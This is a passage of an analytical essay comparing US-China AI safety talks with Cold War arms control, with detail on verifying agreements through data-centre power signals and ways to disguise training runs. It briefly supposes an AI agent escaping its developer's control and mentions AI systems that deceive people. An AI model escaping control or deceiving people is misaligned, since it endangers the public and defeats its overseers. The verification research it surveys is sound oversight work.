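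The difference may be shrinking. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that Chinese researchers published about 60% more papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026 than in June 2025. Companies have changed less, and only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any release over the past year.

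The two countries' fears overlap most on misuse. Chan says China quickly saw the security implications when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with much stronger cyberattack abilities, in April 2026. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, the centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, calls misuse by non-state actors perhaps the most promising subject for the official talks. Thomas Greminger, a Swiss diplomat, argues in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get rivals to talk. That is plausible for terrorists and accidents, but much less so for a slowdown, which would require both governments to fear the technology itself.

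Disputes over other issues limit the influence of such contacts now, as they did after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Evangelista mentions trade, the South China Sea and human rights in Xinjiang. Kimmel recalls that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022.

AI is also harder to separate from trade than missiles were, because the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country, according to the Korea Times. An American scientist who proposes limits on computing power may seem to Chinese officials to be defending the export controls.

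### Companies, software and the risk of helping a rival

Cold War governments owned the weapons that the scientists discussed, but private companies build the leading AI systems. A president who agrees to a limit must therefore impose it on competing domestic companies. The Chinese state has strong powers over companies, but Zhao notes that its rules give no independent evaluator a continuing place inside an AI laboratory.

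Many leading AI scientists work for the companies that build AI. Nuclear weapons scientists had divided loyalties too, but company researchers may also own shares in the business whose product they are asked to help restrain, and trade secrecy may prevent them from discussing it. However, they can sometimes persuade their employers to act without waiting for a government, an advantage Millionshchikov lacked.

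Software is also harder to count than missiles. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, notes that diffuse, fast-changing software is harder to monitor than nuclear material. A trained model is a set of files that someone can copy without building anything a satellite could photograph. Inspectors can count chips, but chips are an imperfect guide to what a system can do, as strong Chinese models built with limited computing power show.

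Exchanging safety methods can help a rival in a way that comparing seismic records did not. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and can make it both safer and more capable. A country that is ahead may therefore refuse to share such methods. Joint work can also expose secrets, for instance if scientists have to describe a country's networks to study how AI might attack them. It can also let one partner hide a back door in shared software.

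Bucknall and colleagues judge research on verification and on shared protocols, such as rules for reporting incidents, to be less risky than shared infrastructure or joint testing of models. Verification mostly confirms what a country has already declared, and protocols record what both sides already know. But inspectors could learn about a data centre's security, and a partner could design a flaw into the checking system to cheat later. Some of the researchers work for the forum that supports IDAIS, so they have an interest in finding safe subjects for cooperation, but the reasoning is sound. They also found a useful precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Each country was safer if the other had them, and the early versions were simple enough to explain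 without giving away weapons secrets.

### What could play the part of seismology?

Seismology gave both sides physical measurements that their own experts could check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent, because no method can detect a potentially harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers may still be able to verify narrower facts, such as whether a data centre is training a large model.

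Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check an agreement on the use of thousands of AI chips:

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips record what they have done | Unsolved security problems, including suppliers that the other side distrusts |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
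| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare measurements with the declared work | Researchers still have to solve technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Hard to prove to other countries |

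Governments could start using the last three fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress.

Power meters are the closest parallel to seismology. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, about once a second, and the data centre's power use rises and falls with this rhythm. Answering users' questions also takes a lot of power but has no steady rhythm.

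Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this signal and adapted a method from sonar to follow the rhythm as it drifts. In five-minute recordings, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm in 1% of recordings of ordinary use. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each cycle enormously, hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but with a full day of observation they still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. Like muffling a nuclear test in a cavity, this way of cheating is possible but expensive, since training needed 93% to 267% more computing in small-scale tests of the disguise.

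False alarms would create the same problem as earthquakes. When run over a full day, the method gave a false alarm 0.1% of the time. At that rate, testing each of 100 data centres once a day would produce about 37 false alarms a year. In 1963 Moscow refused even the seven inspections a year that Washington wanted.

These results come from a computer model of a data centre. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used real measurements, but from a single chip. He recorded the chip's current during permitted work, then had a program flag anything that looked different. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour unless inspectors found a way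 to combine the readings.

The method also depends on an honest first recording, one that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows of permitted work used to set the alarm level, the program completely missed one kind of disguised training and gave no sign of a problem. Western experts had a similar worry about Soviet-run seismic stations in 1958.

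Other ideas are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that the declared work matched the record.

Power meters also have a political disadvantage. Seismologists could detect many explosions from outside the country, but a power meter has to be installed at the rival's data centre, like the black boxes of 1962. It cannot find a secret data centre or show whether a model is dangerous. It might help enforce a limit on training, but not a ban on systems that deceive people.

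*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) urges researchers to start early and suggests that good verification could help bring about agreements. Scientists' dialogues suit this work because participants can develop methods before their governments want them. But verification alone will not give either government a reason to accept a limit. The argument against missile defence provided such a reason, and no argument about AI is yet as precise or as widely accepted. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports doubts that experts on military AI agree enough to play the part that the ABM experts did. A technical idea that serves both sides could help scientists gain influence in future, but it does not do so yet.

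### Which precedent fits?

Supporters of arms control point out that rivals have limited weapons that both considered vital. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, call for an AI deal between Washington and Beijing because unchecked escalation by either could endanger everyone. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Today, 2026) describes an initiative whose organisers say governments, companies and experts must act before today's choices become constraints. The missed chance to ban MIRVs supports their argument for acting early.

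R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues the opposite, that the United States should talk but sign nothing. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934, after the other powers had spent years planning their navies around the limits. Japan's withdrawal is a good reason to want verification and a way out, but the treaty appeared to work for about a decade.

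Others think only confidence-building measures are feasible. Lonergan argues in War on the Rocks (2026) that AI has too many civilian uses, and too uncertain a military future, for great powers to accept limits now. She points to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the United States used to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. Such measures suit present conditions because they need neither parity nor inspectors. But they are also easy to abandon, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. Governments can pursue both these measures and limits, as Washington and Moscow did in 1963 when they set up the hotline and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

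A third view is that governments should report AI accidents the way they report disease outbreaks. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of finding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. An AI agent that escapes its developer's control could also spread across borders, and a warning would help other countries without requiring anyone to limit research. But a government may hide an accident that would embarrass it or reveal forbidden work, as the Soviet Union did after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

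Disease reporting is the best model for handling accidents and misuse, where the two countries' fears overlap most. Arms control is the better precedent for limits on training or on military systems, but most of the conditions for it are missing. Scientists could already help with reporting by agreeing on what counts as an AI incident, which Bucknall and colleagues list among the less risky subjects for cooperation.
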